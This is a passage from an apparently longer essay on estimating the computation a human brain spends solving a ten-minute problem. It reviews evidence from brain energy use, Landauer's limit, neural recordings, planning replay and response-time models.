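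An early experiment came close to testing the ten-minute problem directly. In *The Effect of Mental Arithmetic on Cerebral Circulation and Metabolism*, Sokoloff, Mangold and colleagues (1955) used the nitrous oxide method on 13 healthy young men from a university. They measured each man twice, once while he relaxed as far as the procedure allowed and once while he did mental arithmetic. An experimenter began reading problems aloud five minutes before the second measurement and continued throughout its ten minutes. The men wore face masks and could not speak, so every answer was a whole number from one to five, which they showed on the fingers of one hand. As soon as a man answered, rightly or wrongly, he got another problem.

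The brain's average oxygen use was identical in the two conditions, and its blood flow did not change. The men were clearly doing something different, though. Their average pulse rose from 73 to 78 beats per minute, and in the six experiments where the researchers recorded brain waves, the waves shifted from a typical resting pattern to faster rhythms of lower voltage.

The experiment could still have missed a small rise. It compared oxygen use in only eleven men, because one man froze and could not answer even the simplest problem, and the blood analysis failed for another. Before the arithmetic began, their brains were already using 4.0 cubic centimetres of oxygen per minute for every 100 grams, compared with 3.3 in another group of rested young men whom the same team had measured in the same way. For a brain of 1,400 grams, that is roughly 20 watts compared with 16. The researchers suspected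 anxiety, because the men behaved as though they were taking an examination, even during the preparations. Comparing each man with himself removes some of this variation, but a method that produces an unexplained gap of 4 watts between two resting groups is not well suited to detecting a rise of 1 watt.

Sokoloff and colleagues offered several explanations for the result. Thinking might use no energy beyond what the brain needs to maintain itself. The brain might convert its fuel into useful energy more efficiently during mental work. Some regions might have become more active and others less, leaving the total unchanged. Or the neurons doing the arithmetic might be too small a part of the brain to show up in a crude measurement of the whole. Of these explanations, later brain imaging best supports a shift in activity between regions.

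### The 5% figure

Jamadar and colleagues conclude that goal-directed thinking uses only about 5% more energy than rest. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025) conclude that the increase is typically no more than 5% in their own review of the evidence, *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*.

The agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it looks. Jamadar and colleagues took the 5% figure from earlier work. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka support it with four references, three by the neuroscientist Marcus Raichle, alone or with a co-author, and one to an early version of the Jamadar review. Few researchers have measured the change across the whole brain during a mental task, and their results vary. Per Roland's group reported a rise of about 10% in 1987. A year later, Richard Haier's group found no significant change in people taking a test of abstract reasoning. The evidence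 is consistent with a figure of about 5%, but also with 2% or 8%.

Energy use changes more in single regions than in the brain as a whole. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that a region's use of oxygen or glucose rarely changes by more than 25%, and that its overall energy use rises by at most 50%. Some researchers have found that lactate, another substance involved in energy use, more than doubles in an active region, while others have found no change. Lactate is a poor measure of total energy use because the chemical pathway it reflects produces little ATP.

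These regional rises barely raise the brain's total energy use because other regions use less during the task. The best-known of these other regions form the default mode network, which is more active when a person's mind is wandering than when they are concentrating on something in front of them. Activity there falls when a task begins and recovers when it ends. Measuring only the regions that a task engages would therefore overstate how much extra energy the whole brain uses.

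Energy use is also a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Jamadar and colleagues describe an experiment that used PET and fMRI together to scan people doing a demanding task at several levels of difficulty. Most of the change in brain activity and glucose use came when people went from resting to doing the easy version, and making the task harder added little. Practice may matter more, since Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka report that energy use tends to be highest when people are learning a completely new skill and can fall back to its resting level after training. A student might therefore use more extra energy on the ten-minute problem than a mathematician who has solved many like it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

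### Chess players and the feeling of effort

When researchers measured chess players in a laboratory, the players did not use significantly more energy during a game than when they sat and rested. Yet a popular claim holds that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments, at least twice what an average person uses. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka could not find the source of this number, but suspect that somebody noticed the players' high heart rates and assumed that the rest of the body was working equally hard.

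The brain could not account for the claimed figure. At 20 watts, it uses about 410 kilocalories in a whole day. A 5% rise during hard thinking would add 1 watt, or about 7 kilocalories over eight hours. Players may well lose weight at tournaments, but stress is a more likely cause than thinking.

Other whole-body measurements are consistent with this. Reading, writing and studying use between 0% and 50% more energy than lying in bed. Much of the difference comes from posture, because people usually read and write sitting up. Reading in a chair uses the same energy as just sitting, or slightly more. By comparison, slow walking roughly doubles the body's energy use.

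Hard thinking nevertheless feels effortful, and people tend to avoid it. Some psychologists explained this with the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control uses up glucose and that people tire as their glucose runs low. Researchers reported that consuming glucose could reverse mental fatigue, but others could not reproduce the effect, and more recent work has questioned whether the experiments used to study ego depletion work at all. The amounts of glucose also do not fit the theory, because the fall after a mental task is much smaller than the dose that supposedly restored performance.

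Researchers do not agree on what should replace this theory. Many psychologists now regard the feeling of effort as a motivational signal that something else might be a better use of a person's time. One group found that long periods of demanding work cause glutamate, which neurons use to signal to one another, to build up in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, but not in the visual cortex. They suggested that people tire because the brain has trouble keeping glutamate below toxic levels. These explanations could both be partly right, and neither requires the brain to use much more energy. How hard the ten-minute problem feels is therefore not a measure of the energy it takes, and even less a measure of the computation.

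### Why a small rise does not mean little computation

Treating the 5% as the share of the brain's activity that serves the problem requires two assumptions that there is little reason to believe: that nothing the brain was already doing at rest could contribute to the problem, and that the brain does the same amount of computation per joule at rest and at work. With these assumptions and a capacity of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the earlier formula gives 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for the ten-minute problem.

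Unlike a muscle, the brain is never close to inactive. A resting muscle may use as little as one-seventieth of the oxygen it uses during intense exercise. But most neurons keep firing at some rate even when they have nothing particular to respond to, and a person told to stop thinking about a task starts to remember, imagine or plan instead. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka give the example of someone who stares at a crossword without trying to solve it. This person saves very little energy, because the background activity continues and other brain systems become active instead of the ones that would have found the words.

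Suppose that the regions a person uses for mathematics normally use 4 watts, and that the regions most active when the mind wanders use another 4. When the person starts the ten-minute problem, the mathematical regions rise to 5 watts and the others fall to 3.5. The whole brain's power rises by only half a watt, or 2.5%, which is an extra 300 joules over ten minutes. But the mathematical regions use 3,000 joules in that time, and much of that may have gone into solving the problem. These numbers are invented, but the regional changes are within the range that researchers have observed.

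Activity in the same part of the brain can also serve different purposes. A neuron that fires once a second while a person daydreams may still fire once a second while they do algebra, but at different moments and in response to different inputs. Its energy use would be almost the same in both cases, so no measurement of fuel use could detect the difference.

Biologists have suggested several reasons why neurons stay so active. Regular firing may protect them from a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds. When mice go without food, neurons in their visual cortex fire as many spikes as before but save energy by holding their resting voltage less steady. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that background activity also keeps neurons ready to respond. A quieter brain would use less energy but would be slow to start on a new task. If so, part of the energy a person uses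 at rest makes it possible to think quickly later, and it is hard to say how much of that energy to count towards the next problem.

The extra energy might also go to things other than computation. Anxiety may have raised the brain's energy use in the 1955 experiment even before the arithmetic began, and learning uses energy to make physical changes in cells. The 5% could therefore overestimate the share as well as underestimate it. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka argue more generally against treating each mental operation as if it used a fixed amount of energy, since most of the brain's energy goes to keeping the brain running, whatever the person is doing.

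### An energy audit of the cortex

Another approach is to decide which of the brain's processes count as computing and estimate the energy they use, whether the brain is resting or working. In *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, Levy and Calvert (2020) estimated that the cortex uses 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for long-distance communication. In the version published in 2021, the estimates are about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication, or 35 times as much.

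The result depends on an unusual definition of computation. *Neural computation from first principles* (2016), an earlier paper on the same theory, treats each neuron as estimating some hidden quantity from the signals it receives. The neuron transmits its estimate through the timing of its spikes, and a shorter gap since the last spike means a larger value. Spending more energy at the synapses makes the estimate more accurate. In this theory, computation means forming the estimate, while sending the spike along the neuron's fibres to other cells counts as communication.

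Small changes in this approach have produced very different figures. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) divided a neuron's energy use between computation and communication differently, assigning 99.998% to communication. They predicted that one aspect of the computation would come close to the lowest energy per bit that physics allows. By 2020 Levy and Calvert were describing a neuron's computation as about 10⁸ times less efficient than that limit. The figures differ because Levy and his co-authors counted different things as computation in the two papers.

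A more basic reason not to treat 0.1 watts as the power of human thought is that a single neuron's estimate is of no use until it reaches other neurons. What a network can work out depends on which signals go where, so a measure of the energy needed to solve a problem should probably include the 3.5 watts. The audit is more useful for showing that the brain, like a computer chip, may use much more energy moving information than combining it.

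The 0.1 watts and the familiar 20 watts also measure different things. The 20 watts is the energy in the glucose that the whole brain consumes, while the audit's 0.1 watts includes only energy used in the cortex, measured after conversion into ATP, when some has already been lost as heat.

### The ten-minute problem in joules

A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying each power by 600 seconds gives the energy for the ten-minute problem:

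| What the figure includes | Power | Energy in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the brain uses | 20 W | 12,000 J |
| The rise above rest, at 5% | 1 W | 600 J |
| Computation in the cortex, as Levy and Calvert define it | 0.1 W | 60 J |

The total of 12,000 joules is about 3 kilocalories, the energy in less than a gram of sugar. It is the most certain of the three figures, and would fall only to about 10,000 joules if the brain used 17 watts. The extra energy, put at 600 joules, could be anywhere from nothing to about 1,200 joules, given the range of whole-brain results. The 60 joules would be 120 with the audit's 2020 figure. This energy is not part of the 600 joules, because the cortex would also use it during ten minutes of daydreaming.

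To turn joules into a number of operations, we need to know how much energy each operation takes. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) describes a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier that uses 10⁻¹⁰ joules for a spike and 10⁻¹⁴ joules for a synaptic event. If 10¹¹ neurons each fire once a second, the spikes take 10 watts. If 10¹⁵ synapses each receive one spike a second, the synaptic events take another 10 watts, for a total of 20 watts. Over ten minutes there would be 6 × 10¹⁷ synaptic events, and a 5% rise in all this activity would add 3 × 10¹⁶. At Carlsmith's 1 to 100 FLOPs per event, the extra activity would come to between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

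This calculation assumes that all the energy goes to signalling. Jamadar and colleagues cite a breakdown in which signalling accounts for about 70% of the energy used by grey matter, where the neurons' cell bodies and most synapses are, and only 18% of that used by white matter, which consists mainly of long fibres. The rest goes to maintaining the cells and their resting voltage. There should therefore be fewer synaptic events than Meier's figures imply, unless each takes less energy than he assumed. As described above, the calculation also misses any activity that the brain has redirected, because it counts only added activity.

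### The limit set by physics

Physics offers a ceiling that does not depend on knowing how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release heat. A bit of memory can be in one of two states. Erasing it means forcing it into a standard state, such as 0, whatever it held before. Two possibilities become one, which lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of the number of states it could be in, by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. At temperature *T*, this means that they receive heat of at least:

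> energy per erased bit = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), ln 2 is about 0.693, and body temperature is about 310 kelvin. The minimum is therefore 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Dividing 20 watts by this gives about 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second, or 4 × 10²⁴ during the ten-minute problem.

Sandberg instead gives 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit and 1.6 × 10²² erasures per second. His energy figure matches *kT* multiplied by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. He probably used that instead of the natural logarithm, which would make his minimum energy too low by a factor of 2.3 and his ceiling too high by about the same factor. The error hardly matters when other estimates of the brain's computation differ by powers of ten, but it does affect one of his comparisons. He divides the ceiling among the brain's synapses and gets 20 million operations per second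 for each. The corrected figure is about 8 million, only seven times the 1.2 million FLOP/s needed to run the detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model at a single synapse.

Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes from Carlsmith's conversations with a physicist, argues that if the brain erases fewer than about 10²² bits per second, a computer is unlikely to need more than 10²² FLOP/s to match what the brain can do. Ordinary digital arithmetic erases at least a bit or so per operation, but the argument also depends on the assumption that a computer should not need more operations than the brain has erasures. This assumption is plausible but not a law of physics, since the brain might do something useful without erasing bits, and a digital computer might need many operations to copy it.

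Even with that assumption, the upper limit rules out few estimates. All of Carlsmith's main range is below it, and so is the estimate of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which was calculated by supposing that every neuron needs its own seven-layer network.

The true number of erasures is probably far below the ceiling, because reaching it would require every joule to go into erasing bits with perfect efficiency. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, call Landauer's bound "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", and they extend the point to brains. A process can reach the minimum only if nothing restricts how it happens. A brain has to finish quickly, and its parts can interact only through the connections they have. Each of these constraints unavoidably adds to the energy it uses. Some biological machinery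 does come close to the limit, such as ribosomes, which build proteins in cells and perform their simple decoding within about a factor of ten of it.

Estimates of how much information neurons process suggest how far the brain might be from the Landauer limit. Levy and Calvert calculated that each neuron processes just over 7 bits per second, which comes to about 10¹¹ bits per second for the roughly 16 billion neurons of the cortex. At the Landauer limit, 0.1 watts would be enough to erase more than 10¹⁹ bits per second, over 10⁸ times the cortex's rate. Sandberg reached a similar rate for the whole brain using a simple mathematical model in which a network loses about one bit of information for each spike. With 10¹¹ neurons firing about once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, making it about 10¹¹ times less efficient than physics allows.

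These rates should not replace the estimates in FLOP/s. A bit of information lost in a spike is not an arithmetic operation, and a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires. Counts of synaptic events have the same problem. Michael Frank, a specialist in computing that avoids erasing bits, told Carlsmith that it seemed reasonable to use Landauer's principle to set an upper limit on how many bits a brain erases. But Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) records his caution that we know relatively little about which of the brain's processes matter for thinking.

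## What brain recordings show while someone solves a problem

Energy measurements cannot show what share of the brain's activity serves a problem, because the brain may redirect activity to the problem without using extra energy. Recordings of the activity itself might work better, but researchers would have to measure how much activity takes place during the ten minutes and identify which parts of it help produce the answer, and the second task is much harder.

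### How much of the brain researchers can record

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found no method that had recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Researchers have come closest with the larval zebrafish, which has about 100,000 neurons. Calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell, can cover about 80% of its brain. The same technique can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, or roughly 1% of its brain. But calcium imaging usually takes only 1 to 30 images a second, and it misses individual spikes in many types of neuron.

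Electrodes detect individual spikes, but from far fewer cells. The mouse recordings in *A critical initialization for biological neural networks* (2026) used eight Neuropixels probes, thin silicon needles lined with electrical contacts. Together they picked up as many as 2,962 neurons across the brain. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* (2025) reports 1,012 neurons recorded with six probes in monkeys.

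Researchers can record single neurons in people only when doctors already have a medical reason to put instruments into the brain. *Laminar organization of cellular microcircuits modulating human interictal epileptiform discharges* (2026) describes a probe with 384 active contacts over 7.66 mm, placed in tissue that surgeons were about to remove to treat epilepsy. In *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026) used such probes in six patients in the United Kingdom who were having tubes fitted to drain fluid from the brain. Before that, only a few American centres had reported recordings of this kind. Patients who have fine wires in the brain for longer, while doctors look for the source of their seizures, can take part in ordinary experiments. Ten such patients did a memory task with sounds for *Brain-wide single-neuron bases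 of working memory for sounds in humans* (2025).

In the monkey experiments behind *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025), a probe recording from 384 contacts picked up 54 to 203 neurons per session. A probe that did as well in a human brain would record at most about one in every 400 million neurons.

Functional MRI covers the whole brain without surgery, so researchers can use it on healthy people doing mathematics. Each point in the image is typically a cube 2 or 3 mm on a side. Zanichelli and colleagues report about 16,000 identified cells in a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, and at that density the cube would hold between 130,000 and 430,000 neurons. The scanner takes an image every second or two, and the blood's response peaks about five seconds after a burst of activity. At Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, the neurons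 in a 2 mm cube would fire between 26,000 and 260,000 spikes during a two-second image, and the scanner gives a single number for the cube. Scalp electrodes take hundreds of readings a second, but each electrode picks up the combined activity of several square centimetres of cortex.

Even a small sample of neurons could show roughly what share of the brain is working on a problem, if the sample were random and researchers could tell which neurons were contributing. If 1% of the brain's neurons were working on the problem, a random sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, which is enough to distinguish 1% from 10%. But surgeons place electrodes where the treatment requires, so the sample is far from random, and nothing about a spike shows whether it helped solve the problem.

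### Activity that rises with difficulty

Researchers can look for the brain activity involved in solving a problem by comparing a hard problem with an easy one. Certain areas at the front of the brain and in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back, become more active during many kinds of demanding task, including mathematics, computer code and tests of working memory. People with damage to these areas, known as the multiple demand network, tend to do worse on tests of reasoning.

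The multiple demand network does not always respond more to harder problems, however. Kean, Fung and colleagues scanned groups of 17 to 23 adults solving three kinds of problem for *Evidence from formal logical reasoning* (2026), a study from Evelina Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT. In the first, people had to work out the rule that turned one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. The network responded more when they did this than when they applied a rule they had already been told. It also responded more to hard visual pattern puzzles than to easy ones. But it responded no more to hard syllogisms, which required reasoning backwards from a false consequence, than to easy ones, even though people were slower and less accurate on the hard ones.

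Other frontal and parietal areas did respond more to the harder syllogisms. In *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (October 2025), the same laboratory describes a network of frontal areas that is separate from the multiple demand network. It responds to deduction, finding rules, pattern puzzles, multiplication and division. The ten-minute problem would therefore probably engage both networks. A researcher who measured only the multiple demand network could wrongly conclude that a harder deduction takes no more work.

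Comparing hard problems with easy ones also removes any activity that both require. In the study by Kean and colleagues, the brain's language areas responded strongly to the syllogisms, since people had to read them. The signal there was about 1.9% higher than when people looked at a fixation mark on a blank screen, and making the deduction harder changed it by only 0.04 percentage points. The comparison would leave out this activity, even though reading the question is part of the ten minutes.

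Kean and colleagues tested two people whose language areas were extensively damaged and who could barely understand grammar. One worked out 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, and both scored well above average for their age on pattern puzzles. The language areas are therefore probably not needed for this kind of reasoning once a person has understood the problem. But there were only two patients, and their brains may have reorganised after the damage, so we can't use these results to decide how much of a healthy person's language-area activity to leave out of an estimate of the computation spent on reasoning.

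### Why a stronger signal is not a count of operations

The fMRI signal reflects oxygen in the blood, so a 2% rise in the signal does not mean 2% more computation. The same rise could come from more neurons firing, from the same neurons firing faster, or from extra input that produces few extra spikes. The relation between blood flow and neural activity also varies between regions, so a larger rise in one region than in another does not necessarily mean a larger increase in spikes.

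The height of the signal can also depend on how long a region is active. Suppose a region works at a constant rate for four seconds on an easy problem and eight on a hard one. Because the blood responds slowly, the signal can build up to a higher peak on the hard problem. The region does more total work only because it works for longer. The formula for the human figure already multiplies by time, so treating the higher peak as a larger share would count the extra four seconds twice.

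### Neurons that seem to add up evidence

In some experiments, researchers have linked brain activity to a specific step of a computation. In one of the best-known examples, published in 2002, Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen trained two rhesus monkeys to watch moving dots, some of which drifted together in one direction while the rest moved at random. The monkeys reported the direction by looking at one of two targets as soon as they had decided, usually within a second. As the monkeys did the task, the researchers recorded 54 neurons, one at a time, in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements.

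A neuron's firing rate climbed when the monkey was about to choose the target that the neuron responded to. The rate climbed faster when more of the dots moved together, but it reached about the same level just before the eye movement however many did. Roitman and Shadlen concluded that the neurons keep a running total of the evidence and that the monkey chooses when the total reaches a threshold. Psychologists had already used models of this kind to explain response times.

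Later researchers questioned both parts of this conclusion. The smooth climb was an average over many trials. In 2015 Kenneth Latimer and colleagues argued that on single trials most of the neurons they studied jumped from one firing rate to another, and that jumps at different moments would average out to a ramp. Other researchers disputed their statistical method. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug and found that the monkeys' choices barely changed, while silencing an area that detects motion made the choices much worse. Later experiments found that silencing LIP did affect choices, but the effect faded, perhaps because other areas took over.

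Larger recordings have helped with the first dispute. Natalie Steinemann, Gabriel Stine and colleagues, who recorded the 54 to 203 LIP neurons per session mentioned earlier, could average over neurons during a single decision instead of over many decisions. They found that a weighted sum of the neurons' activity drifted towards a choice with random fluctuations, much as a running total of noisy evidence should. This is good evidence that LIP contains such a total, but it does not show that the monkey needs LIP's copy.

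Even if we accept the original account, we can't tell from it how much computation the decision took. Suppose 200 of these neurons fire 30 times a second during a half-second decision. They produce 3,000 spikes and, with at least 1,000 synapses per neuron, millions of synaptic events. A program that updated the total every hundredth of a second would need 50 additions. We can learn roughly what the neurons represent from the recording, but we still have to choose whether to count spikes, synaptic events or additions.

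The task also differs greatly from the ten-minute problem, which lasts about a thousand times as long. After extensive practice, the monkeys chose between two answers using evidence on a screen. A person working on a proof has to come up with the possible answers, and nobody knows what running total, if any, to look for in the recordings.

### Replay as simulated planning

Planning a route is closer to what people usually mean by reasoning. As a rat runs through a maze, neurons in its hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, each fire when the rat is in a particular place. When the rat pauses, the same neurons sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that traces a path through the maze. These sequences, called replay, may be how the rat considers where to go next.

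Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024), in *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, reanalysed recordings of 187 to 333 rat neurons per session. They trained a program to infer a rat's position from its neurons while it was moving, then applied the program while the rat stood still. They counted a replay whenever the inferred position moved through at least three neighbouring squares in a row. The replayed paths passed through walls less often, and reached the goal more often, than chance would predict.

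The researchers compared these replays with an artificial network of 100 units trained to navigate small mazes. At each step the network could either move or simulate a path of up to eight moves. They counted each move as 400 milliseconds and each simulation as 120, so simulating was worthwhile only if it improved the route enough to make up for the lost time. When they made the network simulate more paths before setting off, it reached the goal in fewer moves, and the improvement continued up to at least 15 simulations.

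The researchers also had 94 people solve similar mazes online. People tended to think for longer in situations where the network was more likely to simulate a path, but the correlation was only 0.19. Distance from the goal predicted thinking time better, with a correlation of 0.27. After the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation with thinking time fell to 0.07.

We can estimate how many operations the artificial network needs to simulate a path. Each imagined move uses three 100-by-100 tables of connection weights, which takes about 60,000 FLOPs, so a path of eight moves takes about 480,000, leaving out the network's inputs and outputs. We can count the rat's replays but can't estimate the computation involved in the same way, because the recordings include only a few hundred of the neurons involved and we don't know what the rest of the brain does with each replay.

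We also do not know whether replay causes the rat's choice. When a replay reached the goal, the rat was more likely to begin its next run in the same direction, but it may already have been planning to go that way. Jensen and colleagues tried to address this by examining several consecutive replays while the rat stayed still. The third was more likely to reach the goal than the first, as expected if each replay improved the plan. It is still possible that rats tend to stop replaying once a path succeeds, though an enforced delay before the next reward makes this less likely.

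There is some evidence of similar activity in people. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. It is hard to see, though, how researchers would build a program to read such replays during mathematics. They can learn which activity goes with which place by watching a rat run, but when a person silently tries a substitution and abandons it, they have nothing to match the activity against.

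### A chip with every part on record

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) recorded all 3,510 transistors of a simulated 6502 chip while it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing the transistors of a simulated chip one at a time and checking whether each of three video games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 mattered for only one or two of the games. This suggests that 55% of the transistors serve at least one game, but it does not show how often each transistor switched, or which of its switches mattered. The transistors that only Donkey Kong needed carry out simple functions, such as part of an addition, that other games might also need,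 so they are not specific to Donkey Kong.

Recording the transistors was misleading in other ways. Some transistors' switching closely followed the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, even though they had no direct role in setting it. A neuron's firing could likewise follow a decision without the neuron having a direct role in making it. Jonas and Kording also averaged the switching over regions of the chip, much as fMRI averages over neurons, and found rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation and revealed little about it.

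Jonas and Kording cautioned that brains differ from the chip: they are noisy and massively parallel, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. They also thought that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that testing a chip one module at a time might lead to a proper description of it. But nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a hierarchy.

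Two other papers try to improve the test. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) argues that neuroscientists first need to agree on what counts as success, and proposes that it should be an accurate and concise summary of the computation. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes trying the methods on artificial networks, which resemble brains more than a chip does because they learn their connections. If neuroscientists can't find a simple description of those networks either, they may have to accept that the brain has none.

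Counting operations requires less understanding than Jonas and Kording wanted. An engineer can add up a language model's FLOPs without knowing what any of them does, and anyone with the full recording of the chip could count how many times its transistors switched. But their results matter for estimating the share of the brain's computation that goes to the problem, because we have to decide which events contributed to the answer.

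### The measurement that would be needed

To measure the share of brain activity that a person could not lose without doing worse on the ten-minute problem, researchers would have to record a random sample of neurons across the brain while the person worked on it. During other attempts at similar problems, they would sometimes silence some of those neurons and sometimes scramble the timing of their spikes while keeping the number the same, then check whether the person became slower or less accurate.

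Disturbing the neurons that control breathing would interfere with the mathematics, so the researchers would need a comparison task, such as reading a novel, to separate the neurons needed for mathematics from those needed for any task. Backup capacity is harder to deal with. If ten neurons share a job that any nine could do, silencing them one at a time would suggest that none of them contributes. The researchers would have to disturb groups of neurons, and the fraction of neurons that seemed to contribute could depend on the size of the groups.

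The closest work to this is on the fruit fly, whose brain has about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a proposal to measure how strongly the fly's neurons affect one another by disturbing them. Only 0.01% of the roughly 20 billion possible pairs are in direct contact, which leaves about 2 million to test. They also describe a simulation, built from the fly's wiring diagram, whose predictions were correct in 91% of 164 comparisons with experiments, mostly about feeding and grooming.

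Researchers have no safe way to disturb individual neurons throughout a healthy person's brain. Even if they could measure exactly what share of the brain's spikes or synaptic events contributes to solving a problem, they would still have to convert it into FLOPs.

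## What response times reveal about the number of mental steps

Neurons are slow, so the time a person takes to answer limits how many steps the brain can carry out one after another, although it doesn't show what the neurons are doing. Researchers can also combine response times with people's errors, or with their moves in a game, to work out what kind of procedure those people probably followed.

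### The hundred-step limit

In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard argued that the slowness of neurons constrains any theory of quick judgements. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, restate the argument. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to respond to its input. If we take five milliseconds as the figure:

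> 500 milliseconds ÷ 5 milliseconds per step = 100 steps in sequence

The chain of neurons between the picture and the answer can therefore be at most about a hundred neurons long. It is probably shorter, because the eye's response and the movement of the mouth take up part of the half-second. AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for the same tasks and were much less general. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain must do a great deal in parallel.

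The limit applies only to depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and not to how much happens at each step. At Carlsmith's rates of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, half a second contains between 5 × 10¹² and 5 × 10¹⁴ events. If there are a hundred steps, each averages at least 50 billion events.

Feldman and colleagues illustrate parallel work with the Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see in two ways, with either of two corners nearest to them. When the view flips, all the corners and edges change together. Their model has 26 units joined by 138 links. Units that fit the same view strengthen each other, and units that fit opposite views suppress each other, until one view dominates. If the network settles after ten rounds, with one signal on every link in each round, the process is ten steps deep but uses 1,380 signals. A network with a million times as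 many links could settle in the same ten rounds, and its response time would not reveal the extra signals.

The number of neurons limits how much work the brain can do in parallel. The million ganglion cells in each eye form about 5 × 10¹¹ possible pairs, but the brain has only about 10¹¹ neurons, so it cannot have a separate neuron for every pair. This rules out some ways of recognising objects but leaves many others possible.

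The limit on depth is much looser for longer tasks. The ten-minute problem allows 120,000 steps of five milliseconds, far more than the few dozen steps a person might list when explaining the solution. Studies of planning suggest step durations between these two extremes. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that used brain recordings to detect people mentally simulating a sequence of events. In some experiments, each simulated step came 40 to 200 milliseconds after the last. In others, the steps were about 800 milliseconds apart, and this slower process may be closer to the conscious experience of planning.

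| Kind of step | Time per step | Most that fit in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron responding to another | 5 ms | 120,000 |
| Fast simulated step | 40 to 200 ms | 3,000 to 15,000 |
| Slow simulated step | 800 ms | 750 |

These figures are the maximum number of steps a person could take in sequence without pausing. The planning experiments did not involve mathematics, so a step in algebra could take more or less time.

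### Adding up evidence to a threshold

For quick choices between two answers, psychologists have detailed models of how people use the time. Sequential-sampling models assume that a person takes in noisy evidence a little at a time and answers when one option is far enough ahead. Some neurons in the monkey's parietal cortex appear to keep a running total of this kind. The best-known version is the diffusion model, which *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* describes. It divides the response time into two parts:

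> response time = decision time + non-decision time

Non-decision time includes preparing and making the movement. Decision time depends on how quickly the evidence builds up and how much of it the person requires. *The Mapping Between Transformed Reaction Time Costs and Models of Processing* explains that evidence builds up more slowly in a harder task, so people take longer and usually make more mistakes. Cautious people also take longer, because they wait for more evidence, but they make fewer mistakes.

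A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose a person has to decide whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Every 50 milliseconds they get one sample of evidence, which favours the correct answer with probability *p*. They answer when one side leads by *T* samples. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, give a formula for how often this rule leads to the correct answer:

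> accuracy = *pᵀ* ÷ (*pᵀ* + (1 − *p*)*ᵀ*)

The average number of samples follows from the accuracy. Each sample moves the lead towards the correct answer by 2*p* − 1 on average, and the lead finishes at *T* when the person is right and −*T* when they are wrong. This gives:

> average samples = *T* × (2 × accuracy − 1) ÷ (2*p* − 1)

If everything other than the decision takes 300 milliseconds, the results are:

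| Task | Lead required | Average samples | Accuracy | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*p* = 0.8) | 2 | 2.9 | 94% | 450 ms |
| Easy (*p* = 0.8) | 4 | 6.6 | 99.6% | 630 ms |
| Hard (*p* = 0.6) | 2 | 3.8 | 69% | 490 ms |
| Hard (*p* = 0.6) | 4 | 13.4 | 84% | 970 ms |

A longer response time does not necessarily mean a harder problem, because a careful person doing an easy task can be slower than a hasty person doing a hard one. Accuracy helps to distinguish caution from difficulty, so researchers fit models to response times and errors together.

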